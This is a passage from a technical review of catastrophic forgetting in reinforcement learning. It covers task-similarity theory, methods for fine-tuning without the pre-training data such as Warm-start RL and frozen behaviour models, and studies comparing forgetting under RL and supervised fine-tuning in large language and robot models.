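Similarity had the opposite effect in the apple-fetching example because the two phases called for opposite moves, whereas the arm needed the same movements in both halves. Similar observations reduce forgetting when they call for the same action and cause the most forgetting when they call for opposite actions.

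### Theories of task similarity

Most theoretical work on this is in supervised learning. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) trained a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of one "teacher" network and then of a second. Like the robot's network, the student had shared hidden units and a separate output layer for each task. It forgot most when the two teachers' first-layer weights were moderately similar. With identical teachers, its error on the first task rose quickly after the switch but settled at a low level. With unrelated teachers, the error took longer to rise and also stayed comparatively small. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can use different hidden units for unrelated teachers but has trouble separating related teachers.

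They also distinguish the features a task needs from the readout, which is how the task uses those features. Deciding whether a digit is odd and deciding whether it is greater than 4 can rely on the same features with different readouts. When they held one kind of similarity fixed and varied the other, forgetting was usually worst at intermediate similarity. Peak forgetting during training was lowest when the tasks had unrelated features and identical readouts, but forgetting at the end of training was lowest when the tasks were identical.

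Two data points are enough to show why the middle can be worst. Suppose a linear model predicts $w \cdot x$ and learns to be correct first on $x_1$ and then on $x_2$. Both vectors have length 1, the angle between them is $\varphi$, and some $w^*$ is correct on both. After the first task, the model's error on $x_2$ has size $m \sin\varphi$, where $m$ is the size of the part of $w^*$ that lies in the plane of the two vectors at right angles to $x_1$. Correcting this error moves $w$ along $x_2$, which changes the prediction on $x_1$ by the error times $\cos\varphi$. The squared error on the first task is then

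$$F = m^2 \sin^2\varphi \cos^2\varphi = \frac{m^2}{4}\sin^2(2\varphi)$$

The sine measures how much is left to correct when training on the second task. The cosine is the inner product of the two gradients, so it measures how far the correction carries over to the first task. Forgetting is zero at 0 degrees because there is nothing to correct, and zero at 90 degrees because the correction doesn't affect the first task. It is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals $0.25\,m^2$, compared with about $0.03\,m^2$ at 10 or 80 degrees.

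Evron and colleagues proved in 2022 that 45 degrees is the worst case for two tasks in linear regression, according to Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*. The later paper considers a second task that is a random variation of the first, made by rotating a random fraction $\alpha$ of the input dimensions. In a model with many more parameters than the data require, the worst-case expected forgetting, suitably normalised, is approximately

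$$\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$$

This peaks at 0.0625 when half the dimensions rotate. In a model with barely enough parameters, forgetting is about $2\alpha$, so it keeps rising as the tasks become more different.

A completely rotated task hardly disturbs the old one because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In two dimensions they are about 45 degrees apart on average, which is the angle that causes the most forgetting. Goldfarb and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that classified handwritten digits when they scrambled a central square of each 28-pixel-wide image. A network with 400 units per layer forgot most when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide. With 20 units per layer, the peak was less pronounced, and completely scrambled images caused about as much forgetting as partly scrambled ones.

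The robot experiment shows no such peak, because the arm forgot everything at both of the largest shifts. But adding a constant to every observation does not generally make the new observations perpendicular to the old ones, so a shift of 10 need not correspond to the far end of the theoretical scale. The theory also assumes that each task is trained on once, whereas an arm that gets past the shifted half goes on to practise both halves in turn. Wołczyk and colleagues note that, in the 2022 analysis, high similarity caused the most forgetting when the tasks kept repeating. *Formalizing Forgetting* reports that, in classification, forgetting increased with the number of classes that the later task did not share with the first. No general rule lets an engineer predict forgetting from similarity alone.

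### A test in reinforcement learning

In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at University College London, Graham (2023) looked for such a relationship in reinforcement learning. The agent had to cross a network of connected points from west to east in as few steps as possible, ideally by a shortcut through the middle. It trained for 2,500 episodes on one network and 2,500 more on an altered version, then returned to the original. Graham ran 100 trials at each of three levels of complexity, with ten degrees of alteration, and measured forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps on the original network.

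These changes ran into the thousands of steps, but Graham found no statistically significant effect of task similarity by itself. On the two simpler kinds of network, average forgetting was high for the most similar tasks, roughly halved when the tasks were a little less similar, and rose again at larger differences. The most complex kind showed no visible trend. Very similar and very different pairs were rare in the data, so the averages at the extremes are unreliable.

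The thesis's measure of forgetting adds to the noise. It takes the absolute change, so an agent that improves on the original network also counts as having forgotten. The agent also chooses its actions partly at random during testing. With the thesis's settings, a perfectly trained agent 20 steps from the goal would be only about 1.3 times as likely to step towards the goal as away from it. Some of the long detours may therefore be unrelated to the second round of training.

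The agent stored its values in a table, so an update for one state and action could not directly alter any other entry. It also started each training episode at a random point, which largely removed the distinction between close and far states. The thesis therefore tests how much a new task overwrites values for situations that both tasks share. It provides little evidence about forgetting on unvisited states in a neural network.

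### Network size and memory size

Larger networks often forget less in supervised learning. Wołczyk and colleagues tested this on the robot sequence with two, three or four layers of 256, 512 or 1,024 units and found no clear relationship between size and forgetting. With two or four layers, vanilla fine-tuning gained no significant benefit from pre-training. With three layers, success on the old jobs still fell to zero at first but recovered fairly quickly. This effect is hard to attribute to size because it disappeared with four layers.

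Cloning worked well at every network size, while EWC tended to fail in networks with two layers. The researchers suspect that when EWC holds a small network's parameters near their old values, the network can't change enough to learn the new tasks. The largest network had only a few million parameters, so we can't tell from this test what happens in models with billions. In the linear theory, worst-case forgetting for half-rotated tasks stays at 0.0625 however many parameters the model has, so size alone doesn't eliminate it.

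The amount of stored data mattered less than one might expect. In the robot experiments, cloning normally used 10,000 stored samples. It still performed well with 100, equal to half of a full-length, 200-step attempt at a single job, although the old skills dropped further at the start of fine-tuning. In Montezuma's Revenge, the largest store always gave the best results, but in some settings its advantage disappeared. The game has more varied scenes than the robot's workspace, so a small store is more likely to leave some out.

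### Lost features or lost behaviour?

An agent may fail at an old job because its hidden layers no longer extract the right information, or because its later layers no longer turn that information into the right movements. When Wołczyk and colleagues compared the network's activations before and during fine-tuning, they used *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ contain a layer's old and new activations on the same recorded states, with one row per state and the average of each column subtracted. For the linear version they used,

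$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is 1 if the layer represents the relations between the states exactly as before, even if it has rotated or uniformly rescaled its activations.

Later layers of the policy network generally changed more than early ones, and the early layers returned towards their old activations. This suggests that the arm lost more of its behaviour than of its basic features. But CKA ignores rotations, so a high score shows only that much of an early layer's information is still there. Even with a score of 1, the layers above may no longer be able to use that layer's output.

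The runs that reset the last layer removed the old behaviour but kept the features. Cloning and EWC kept only part of their advantage in those runs, so Wołczyk and colleagues conclude that both features and behaviour contribute to transfer. However, the stored data used for cloning contain the old policy's action probabilities and can teach the arm its old behaviour again, which weakens the cloning result as evidence for features. EWC could have a similar effect if its penalty pulled the reset layer back towards its old values, but the paper does not specify whether it did.

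### What to check before fine-tuning

An engineer can run the pre-trained policy on the new task and count how often it reaches the states where its old skills matter. If it reaches them regularly, it will practise those skills during ordinary training, and a retention method may bring little benefit. If it never reaches them in 100 attempts, the true rate is probably below 3 per cent, and the skills are at risk of being forgotten.

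The engineer should also test the skills directly in those states before fine-tuning and again soon after it starts, because the robot arm's success rate on one old task fell to zero within 100,000 steps.

Because similarity is a poor guide to interference, a short trial is a better way to estimate it. The engineer can fine-tune a copy of the agent on the new task for a few thousand updates, then use KL divergence to measure how far its policy has moved from the pre-trained one on a few hundred stored old states. If the divergence rises and success in the direct tests falls, the agent needs protection, and the same stored states can be used for behavioural cloning. These states are easy to collect before fine-tuning if someone still has access to the old environment or its recordings.

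## Can an agent keep its skills once the pre-training data are gone?

Replay by behavioural cloning and episodic memory both need recordings from before fine-tuning, but sometimes an engineer has only the trained networks. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) give storage, privacy, licensing and deployment demands as reasons why the old data may be unavailable. Zhou and colleagues add that continuing to train on old data gets slower and more expensive as datasets grow. They call further training without the old data *no-retention fine-tuning*.

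Most research on this question is in *offline-to-online reinforcement learning*. The agent first learns offline, from a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states that people or other policies collected. It then learns online, by acting in the environment. The task usually stays the same in both stages.

### The critic's downward spiral

During offline learning, the critic may overestimate the value of an action that never appears in the dataset, and no new experience will correct the error. Many offline algorithms therefore make the critic pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions that are not in the dataset. Calibrated Q-learning (CalQL) uses the value of a reference policy to limit this pessimism. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) keeps the policy near the actions in the data.

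Zhou and colleagues tested CQL, IQL and CalQL in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm must complete four subtasks. When they removed the dataset at the start of online learning, success with CQL and IQL fell to nearly zero and did not recover. With CalQL, it fell and then recovered, but hardly rose above the pre-trained level. All three worked as intended when the dataset stayed available.

Zhou and colleagues begin their explanation with the critic's training target, $r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$, where $a'$ is an action the current policy would choose in the next state $s'$. The gap between $Q(s,a)$ and this target is the *temporal-difference error*. Early online attempts lead to situations that the dataset does not cover, where the critic has learned to give low values.

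Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10, but the critic's pessimistic estimate is 4. With no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 3.96 when it should be 9.9. The previous step then gets a target of about 3.92, so the error spreads backwards through the attempt. If the critic gives some worse action a value of 5, the actor switches to it and the agent ends up in even less familiar situations. A pessimistic algorithm makes this worse during fine-tuning because it keeps lowering the value of every action missing from the few new attempts.

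Zhou and colleagues call this a downward spiral. In their runs, the critic's values eventually recovered, but by then the policy had lost its pre-trained behaviour.

They also fine-tuned CalQL in the kitchen environment with 0, 5, 10 or 25 per cent of each training batch drawn from the old dataset. With less old data, performance was worse, the critic's values for the old data diverged, and its temporal-difference error on those data grew. The error on the new data stayed small at every percentage, so monitoring only the new data would have missed the problem.

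Pessimism cannot be the whole explanation, because IQL collapsed too, and Zhou and colleagues describe its values as "not conservative at all". *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) suggests that values can also be too high. Pessimistic training covers only states in the dataset, so the critic may keep its initial values in other states. If the agent reaches an overvalued state, it will keep returning until it learns the true value. In two of three simulated locomotion tasks, agents fine-tuned with SAC fell to near-random performance before they recovered. The two accounts are compatible, since a critic can undervalue some unfamiliar states and overvalue others.

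### Warm-start RL

Zhou and colleagues propose Warm-start RL, which keeps the pre-trained actor and critic but discards the dataset. For the first 5,000 steps, the frozen pre-trained policy acts in the environment and fills an empty replay buffer, while neither the actor nor the critic trains. Both then train with SAC, without pessimism or any penalty for deviating from the pre-trained policy. The critic consists of ten networks and gets four updates per environment step.

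The frozen policy mostly stays in situations where the old critic's values are reasonable. The first training targets are therefore less pessimistic, and the critic can adjust to online data without a collapse.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks in which a simulated robot crosses a maze, works in the kitchen or manipulates objects with a five-fingered hand. On most of them, it did better than the other methods that discarded the dataset, and it learned at least as fast as methods that kept it. On a real robot arm inserting a peg, the method raised success from 13 out of 20 trials to 20 out of 20 after 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of training. A method that learned from scratch with the old data in its buffer succeeded in 0 out of 20 trials after 50 minutes. The real-robot result is impressive but covers only one task.

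Further experiments tested why the warm-up works:

- Without it, learning was worse or much less consistent in three environments.
- Filling the buffer with random actions helped little in the kitchen, so the benefit does not come merely from having some data at the start.
- Using 5,000 random samples from the old dataset worked about as well for the hand, slightly worse in the kitchen and much worse in the mazes. The maze dataset covers almost every location, so few of its samples are relevant to a task with a single goal.
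- A warm-up of 1,000 steps sometimes made training unstable, while 20,000 steps slowed progress in one kitchen task.

The agent's performance still drops when training begins, even if the actor stays frozen for another 10,000 or 30,000 steps. With the warm-up, it recovers quickly.

The agent can still lose old behaviour despite this recovery. Zhou and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the pre-trained and fine-tuned policies stayed small on states from the new task but rose on states from the old dataset, eventually to about the same level as with CQL and CalQL. They argue that the agent loses only what is irrelevant to its new task. That is reasonable if only the new task matters, but an owner who also wants the robot to reach other parts of the maze may find that it no longer can.

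The warm-up also cannot protect skills in states that the frozen policy never reaches. A robot arm that cannot open a drawer would spend all 5,000 steps in front of the closed drawer, so the buffer would contain no grasps. Zhou and colleagues did not test this case, because they pre-trained and fine-tuned each agent on the same task.

Warm-start RL also needs a reasonably good starting policy. In the task where the simulated hand had to move a ball, the pre-trained policy almost never succeeded, and the agent learned nothing. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) likewise reports that the method's key limitation is its dependence on the quality of the pre-training data.

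### Are the old data and the old critic worth keeping?

Zhou and colleagues also claim that keeping the old data slows later learning. In their comparison, CalQL, which started from pre-trained networks and kept the data, learned more slowly than RLPD, an online algorithm that started from random parameters. But RLPD also draws half of each batch from the old dataset, so the comparison is evidence against continued pessimistic training and only weak evidence about the effect of the data. A more direct test put the whole dataset into the buffer of Warm-start RL. On average, this didn't help and slightly slowed later learning. In these tasks, then, the main drawback of keeping the data is probably the extra computation.

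The old critic helps more in some tasks than in others. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, it sped up learning in the mazes but brought no further benefit in some other environments. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) compared pre-trained and random critics on six simulated manipulation tasks, using the same pre-trained policy with both. Pre-training the critic helped little and sometimes hurt. They argue that a pre-trained critic learns the returns of the old policy, while fine-tuning needs the returns of a better one. However, their agents kept the old data in the buffer, so the result may not hold when those data are gone.

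*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) replaces the old critic with a new one and trains it briefly on the offline data before online learning starts. An engineer would have to do this before deleting the dataset.

An untrained critic can make a good actor worse. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) paired a moderately good actor with a random critic, and the actor's performance decayed. Dong and colleagues' algorithm is probably less vulnerable because its critic chooses among actions proposed by a base policy and small edits of those actions. A bad critic can choose poorly among these options, but it cannot push the actor towards arbitrary actions.

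### Cloning new data erases old behaviour

Islam and colleagues studied agents that also divide the work this way. A *behaviour model* learns by cloning which actions are plausible in each state, and a separate rule chooses among them. In one algorithm, implicit flow Q-learning (IFQL), the behaviour model proposes 32 or 64 actions, and the agent takes the one to which the critic assigns the highest value.

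These agents normally continue cloning the behaviour in the replay buffer during fine-tuning. This helps preserve the old behaviour as long as the buffer contains old data. Once the old data are gone, the behaviour model learns to copy the agent's own recent choices.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows how quickly this can narrow the behaviour. Suppose the model proposes grasping an object from the left 10 per cent of the time and from the right 90 per cent, and the critic currently rates left grasps higher. The probability that at least one of 32 independent proposals is a left grasp is $1 - 0.9^{32}$, or about 97 per cent, so the new data consist almost entirely of left grasps. If the behaviour model clones these data, it will soon stop proposing right grasps, and the agent can't return to them even if the critic later rates them higher.

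The remedy is to freeze the behaviour model and keep training the critic. Islam and colleagues tested this with three algorithms on 35 simulated tasks in seven environments, training each agent for a million updates offline and a million steps online. Without the old data, continuing to train the behaviour model by cloning led to collapse. Agents with a frozen behaviour model kept improving and often came close to agents that had kept the data.

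They also tested different stopping points for cloning. In *cube-double*, a robot arm arranges two cubes, and in *antsoccer-arena*, a legged robot dribbles a ball to a target. The table gives the final success rates.

| Cloning stopped after | cube-double | antsoccer-arena |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 500,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 steps | 0.61 | 0.51 |
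| 1 million steps (never) | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Stopping at once worked best on both tasks, and never stopping worked worst. The differences between the middle rows may be noise, because Islam and colleagues used only three random seeds per task. They do not say which algorithm produced these figures. Elsewhere in the paper, agents that continued cloning on the same two tasks had a final success rate of 0.000, so 0.40 and 0.19 are not typical of all the algorithms.

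Other measurements support the explanation. With continued cloning, the behaviour model's error on held-out old data rose sharply within the first 100,000 steps. Its actions became less varied, and the critic became worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones. Making the cloning penalty ten times weaker or stronger did not prevent the collapse. Filling the buffer with 25,000 steps from the pre-trained policy did, but the agents still learned much better if cloning stopped.

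Freezing works only if the behaviour model can represent several good actions in the same state. The successful agents used flow or diffusion models, which can do this. A simple Gaussian policy has a single peak. If a robot passes an obstacle on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the other half, the fitted Gaussian will be centred on the obstacle. When Islam and colleagues gave IFQL a Gaussian behaviour model, it made no progress online.

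ReBRAC, another algorithm with a Gaussian policy, also failed with or without continued cloning. This is weaker evidence against Gaussian policies, because without cloning, ReBRAC had no frozen model to draw on. The link to the frozen model matters for flow models too. Flow Q-learning, one of the algorithms, trains a separate actor and penalises it for departing from the frozen model. On cube-double, its success rate was 0.977 with this penalty and 0.000 without it.

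These results are consistent with the success of replay by behavioural cloning in the robot and NetHack experiments of Wołczyk and colleagues, because a cloning loss preserves whatever behaviour is in its data. Replay clones old behaviour on old states, while the agents here cloned their own new behaviour on new states. An engineer who is allowed to keep even a small part of the old dataset might therefore still use replay, which worked with only 100 stored samples in one robot experiment.

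Freezing also limits an agent like IFQL, which can only take actions that its behaviour model proposes. If a useful pull on a drawer handle makes up one in 1,000 proposals, a set of 32 proposals will include one only about 3 per cent of the time. This would be a serious handicap when there is a state coverage gap. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour model may need to adapt if the environment changes a lot. Freezing doesn't guarantee the old behaviour either, since the critic can start choosing different proposals in old states.

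### When to rely on the policy or the data

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, offer a rule for deciding what to preserve. They compare the pre-trained policy's average return with the average return of the attempts in the dataset:

- If the policy does better, fine-tuning should stay close to it, for example by using a warm-up.
- If the dataset does better, the agent should keep training on the dataset.
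- If the two are about equal, either approach should work.

They tested this in 63 settings, pairing each of 21 datasets with three pre-training algorithms, and ran each setting with ten random seeds. The prediction was correct in 24 of the 32 settings where the policy was better, 19 of the 23 where the dataset was better, and 2 of the 8 where they were about equal. Overall, it was correct in 45 of the 63 settings, or 71 per cent, and the result was the opposite of the prediction in only 3. Predicting a win for methods based on the policy every time would have been correct in 27 settings, or 43 per cent.

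The rule is informative only when the policy and the data differ clearly. Li and colleagues also compared the better of two methods on each side, so an engineer who must choose one method in advance may do worse.

The rule helps explain why studies disagree about retaining data. Warm-start RL beat RLPD in a large maze, where the pre-trained policy was useful, but lost clearly when a robot hand had to move a ball. Li and colleagues also found that the warm-up does not always keep the critic accurate on old data. In one example where the dataset was better than the policy, the critic's squared error on the old data exceeded 1,000 and its values diverged. In another where the policy was better, the error peaked near 100 and the values did not diverge.

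An engineer who must delete a dataset can judge the risk by comparing the recorded attempts with the policy trained on them. If the attempts are much better, deletion loses knowledge that the policy never acquired. In 13 of the 23 settings of this kind, agents that kept the data did better with all their parameters reset than with the pre-trained ones.

Average return, however, is a crude measure. A dataset of clumsy grasps may have a low average and still be the only record of what happens once the drawer is open. Li and colleagues note that their rule leaves out coverage of states and actions. They also measure success only on the new task, so the rule does not show how to preserve other skills.

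### Roll-ins by the old policy

An agent can also practise far states without any recordings if something takes it there. In Uchendu and colleagues' Jump-Start RL, a fixed *guide policy* acts for the first $h$ steps of each attempt, called the *roll-in*, and the policy in training then takes over. At first $h$ covers nearly the whole attempt, and it shrinks to zero as the policy in training improves. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the method as replacing the task's starting states with easier ones that the guide produces.

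This is promising for an imperfect cloning gap. Suppose a copied policy opens the drawer and reaches the cylinder in 13 per cent of attempts. A frozen version used as the guide would still reach the cylinder that often even if the new policy got worse at opening the drawer, so the new policy would keep getting practice with the cylinder.

Roll-ins by the old policy cannot close a state coverage gap, because an old policy that has never opened a drawer will always hand over in front of a closed one. The theory of Jump-Start RL makes the same limitation explicit. Its performance guarantee requires a finite number $C$ such that, for every step $h$ and every kind of state $z$,

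$$p^{\text{best}}_h(z) \le C\, p^{\text{guide}}_h(z)$$

The left side is the probability that the best policy is in a state of kind $z$ at step $h$, and the right side is $C$ times the same probability for the guide. Two states are of the same kind if their relevant features match. The guide must visit every kind of state that the best policy visits, but it does not need to choose the right actions. If the guide never opens the drawer, no finite $C$ is large enough and the guarantee does not hold.

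A guide that succeeds very rarely is not much better. If the best policy always has the drawer open at some step and the guide has it open at that step in one attempt out of 1,000, $C$ is at least 1,000. For problems with a finite table of states, the bound on the remaining loss of return is proportional to $C/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the amount of training data. The same guarantee therefore takes a million times as much data with $C = 1{,}000$ as with $C = 1$. Less data may be enough in practice, because the bound covers the worst case.

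A different guide could solve the problem. Uchendu and colleagues allow any reasonable policy as a guide, including a hand-written one, so an engineer could write a short program that opens the drawer and then hands control to the policy being trained. That policy could practise the old skill from the start of training.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Jump-Start RL worked best with a slower handover from the old policy to the new one when the old policy was nearly optimal, and a faster handover when it was mediocre. Their automatic version estimates whether the old and new policies together outperform the old policy alone. In nine locomotion settings, it improved about as much as SAC by the end of training, but its performance dropped much less along the way.

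### Resets to far states

A simulator can place the agent directly in a far state. Researchers have mostly used such resets to make exploration easier. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) starts the agent near the end of a recorded game and gradually moves the starting point back to the beginning. *DiscoDemo* (2026) does this with 20 demonstrations of a robot task, moving a starting point back once the agent succeeds in 9 of its last 10 attempts from there. When the agent has mastered half the demonstrations from their first step, every copy of the simulator switches to the task's ordinary starting states.

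Some of the robot arm's attempts could begin with the drawer already open. The arm would then practise its grasp throughout fine-tuning, even before it learned to open the drawer. A reset can supply the far states that are missing when there is a state coverage gap, which a roll-in by the old policy cannot do. These studies did not measure forgetting, so this benefit is an inference from how resets change the training data.

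*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) relies on resets and assumes that the agent can start in any chosen state. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023), a survey, notes that reset methods typically need a fully controllable simulator. With a real robot, a person can open a drawer between attempts but cannot exactly recreate every earlier position and movement. Uchendu and colleagues add that resetting the agent to exact states from a few demonstrations covers a narrower range of states than roll-ins do.

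Engineers also need to know which far states to restore for the agent to practise. They may lose this knowledge when they delete the old dataset if it was the only record of the agent's earlier tasks. Saving a list of simulator settings first would avoid this, if the rules that require the deletion allow it.

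## Do large pre-trained models forget less under reinforcement learning?

People who fine-tune a published language or robot model usually don't have its pre-training data, and no list of simulator settings could cover everything the model can do. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this matters less than the experiments with small networks imply, because large models seem to forget little during reinforcement learning. A study from July 2026 disputes this.

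Wołczyk and colleagues tested whether a robot arm could still do the later parts of the task it was learning, but the newer studies on both sides mostly train a model on one task and then test it on others, such as general-knowledge questions after training in mathematics. They therefore mainly measure the loss of old tasks, and are weak evidence on whether forgetting slows the learning of the new one.

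### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning compared

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task, they trained some copies by supervised fine-tuning on supplied answers and others by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They then tested every copy on six unrelated benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

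Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, varying the settings, and traced the best retention each method achieved at each level of new-task performance. A single run of each method would be a poor comparison, because a model that has learned little will also have forgotten little. As the new-task score rose, scores on old tasks stayed nearly flat with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss of earlier ability. In chemistry and tool use, the losses became steep only as the model approached its highest accuracy on the new task. Reinforcement learning also kept more of the old ability when the researchers trained OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in a simulator and tested it on opening and closing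 drawers.

In 2025, *Retaining by Doing* reported the same advantage in language models, and Lai and colleagues reported it in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes in images as well as text.

These studies disagree about the cause. Lai and colleagues credit negative examples, because reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely, while supervised fine-tuning uses only right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by comparing four training methods, which differed in whether the model learned from its own outputs and whether it was penalized for wrong answers. Models trained on their own outputs retained more, with or without negative examples. *Retaining by Doing* also attributes the advantage to training on the model's own outputs, known as on-policy data.

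The reason may be that the model's own outputs limit how far one update can move it. Suppose the model would phrase a correct answer in a certain way once in 1,000 attempts. If the supplied answer has that phrasing, supervised fine-tuning makes it more likely at every step. GRPO with eight samples per prompt would produce that phrasing in less than 1 per cent of its groups of samples, and would mostly reinforce correct answers that the model already gives. This explains why the model changes little on the new task's prompts, but it does not establish that the model's answers to other prompts are also protected. The evidence for that is a correlation between forgetting and KL divergence on the new task.

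### Robot models trained on one task after another

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, made a stronger claim about large robot models, which they call vision-language-action models. They trained these models on several tasks in turn, with no access to earlier tasks, no KL penalty and no other retention method. Researchers commonly treat this sequential fine-tuning as a lower bound for other methods because earlier work found that it causes severe forgetting.

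Most of their tests used OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs several movements at a time, and LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. The researchers first trained each model on a few demonstrations so that it had some success from the start. They then applied GRPO and measured forgetting as

$$\text{Forgetting} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(S_{j,j} - S_{T,j}\right)$$

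where $T$ is the number of tasks and $S_{i,j}$ is the success rate on task $j$ after training on task $i$. A negative value means that earlier tasks improved during later training. Held-out tasks are similar tasks that the model never trained on. The table gives success rates in per cent and changes in percentage points, averaged over three random seeds.

| Model and task set | Success at the start | Success at the end | Forgetting | Change on held-out tasks |
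|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO spatial | 56.9 | 81.2 | 0.3 | +5.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO object | 55.6 | 93.2 | 1.0 | +5.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO long-horizon | 83.0 | 89.8 | −2.4 | +3.3 |
| Pi-0, RoboCasa | 18.9 | 29.5 | −0.1 | +2.7 |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill | 51.6 | 70.9 | −1.0 | +11.0 |

There was almost no forgetting for retention methods to prevent here, and some of them slowed learning. On the spatial tasks, the model scored 66.1 per cent with EWC and 80.2 per cent with replay of expert demonstrations. Training on all five tasks at once reached 85.8 per cent, but Hu and colleagues closed the gap to that score by doubling the training on the weakest task. Changing the task order, the lighting or the camera position made little difference, and retention stayed high over a sequence of 30 tasks.

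The tasks may have made this easy. In every spatial task, the robot picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate, and only the bowl's starting position varies. In every object task, it puts a grocery item in a basket. Practice on one such task should help with the next, much as similar observations did little harm to Wołczyk and colleagues' arm when they required the same movement. RoboCasa and the long-horizon set are more varied, but the models gained only 11 and 7 points there, so they had less new skill to lose. But similarity cannot fully explain this, because supervised fine-tuning on the same bowl tasks caused severe forgetting.

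### Removing one ingredient at a time

Hu and colleagues attribute the result to a combination of on-policy reinforcement learning, a large pre-trained model and *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 32 has about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

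A correction this small can still store what the model learns, because the reward for each attempt is 0 or 1 and carries at most one bit. A run of about 50,000 attempts therefore provides at most about 50,000 bits, while the adapter has about 100 million parameters.

The researchers removed each ingredient in turn on the spatial tasks:

| Training | Success at the start | Success at the end | Forgetting | Held-out success at the end |
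|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 56.9 | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning | 56.9 | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| A small network with 12 million parameters | 66.8 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| All parameters trained, without LoRA | 56.9 | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that all three are necessary. They note that earlier studies of language models had found on-policy training sufficient by itself.

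The supervised model clearly forgot the earlier tasks after learning them thoroughly. Since no success rate can exceed 100 per cent, the figures imply that it succeeded at least 91 per cent of the time on those tasks just after it had trained on them.

The other two runs look more like training that broke down. Without LoRA, by the same arithmetic, success on the earlier tasks was at most 50 per cent just after training on them, which is probably lower than before any fine-tuning. For the small network, it was at most 28 per cent, down from 67 per cent at the start. These models got worse at the tasks while training on them, so the runs are poor evidence of how well a full-parameter model keeps what it has successfully learned.

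The learning rate may be the cause. Hu and colleagues kept the LoRA run's rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ when they trained all the parameters, and full training usually needs a lower rate than LoRA. The small network also differed from OpenVLA-OFT in its design and pre-training, so we cannot attribute its failure to size alone.

A comparison of the weight changes suggests the same conclusion. Raising LoRA's rank from 32 to 512 made its updates almost as complex, on average, as those of full training (an effective rank of 303 versus 325), but forgetting rose only to 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from uneven changes, because full training altered some layers far more than others. But the total change, measured by the nuclear norm, was also about ten times larger with full training, as a high learning rate would produce.

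To explain the benefit of a large model, the researchers measured how far the new task's gradient $g$ points in directions that matter to the old tasks:

$$E_F(g) = \frac{g^{\top} F g}{g^{\top} g}$$

Here $F$ is the diagonal Fisher matrix for the old tasks, the kind of importance measure EWC uses. The value averaged 0.02 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.16 for the small network, which suggests that there is less interference in the large model. But the researchers first divided each matrix by its largest entry. The largest of several billion entries may be far more extreme than the largest of 12 million, and that alone could make the large model's value smaller.

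### Adding demonstrations to robot training

The losses used to reduce forgetting may be useful for other reasons, even if a large robot model forgets little. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, presented at a workshop in July 2026, tested two of them on OpenVLA with a LoRA adapter: a KL penalty towards a model trained on 2,000 demonstrations, and behavioural cloning of those demonstrations. The study compared both with ordinary PPO, in scenes like those used for training and in scenes with altered objects, instructions or starting conditions.

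| Training | Environment steps | Success in familiar scenes | Success in altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | none | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| PPO | 1 million | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| PPO | 2 million | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| PPO starting from the demonstration-trained model | 1 million | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| PPO with the KL penalty | 1 million | 0.93 | 0.77 |
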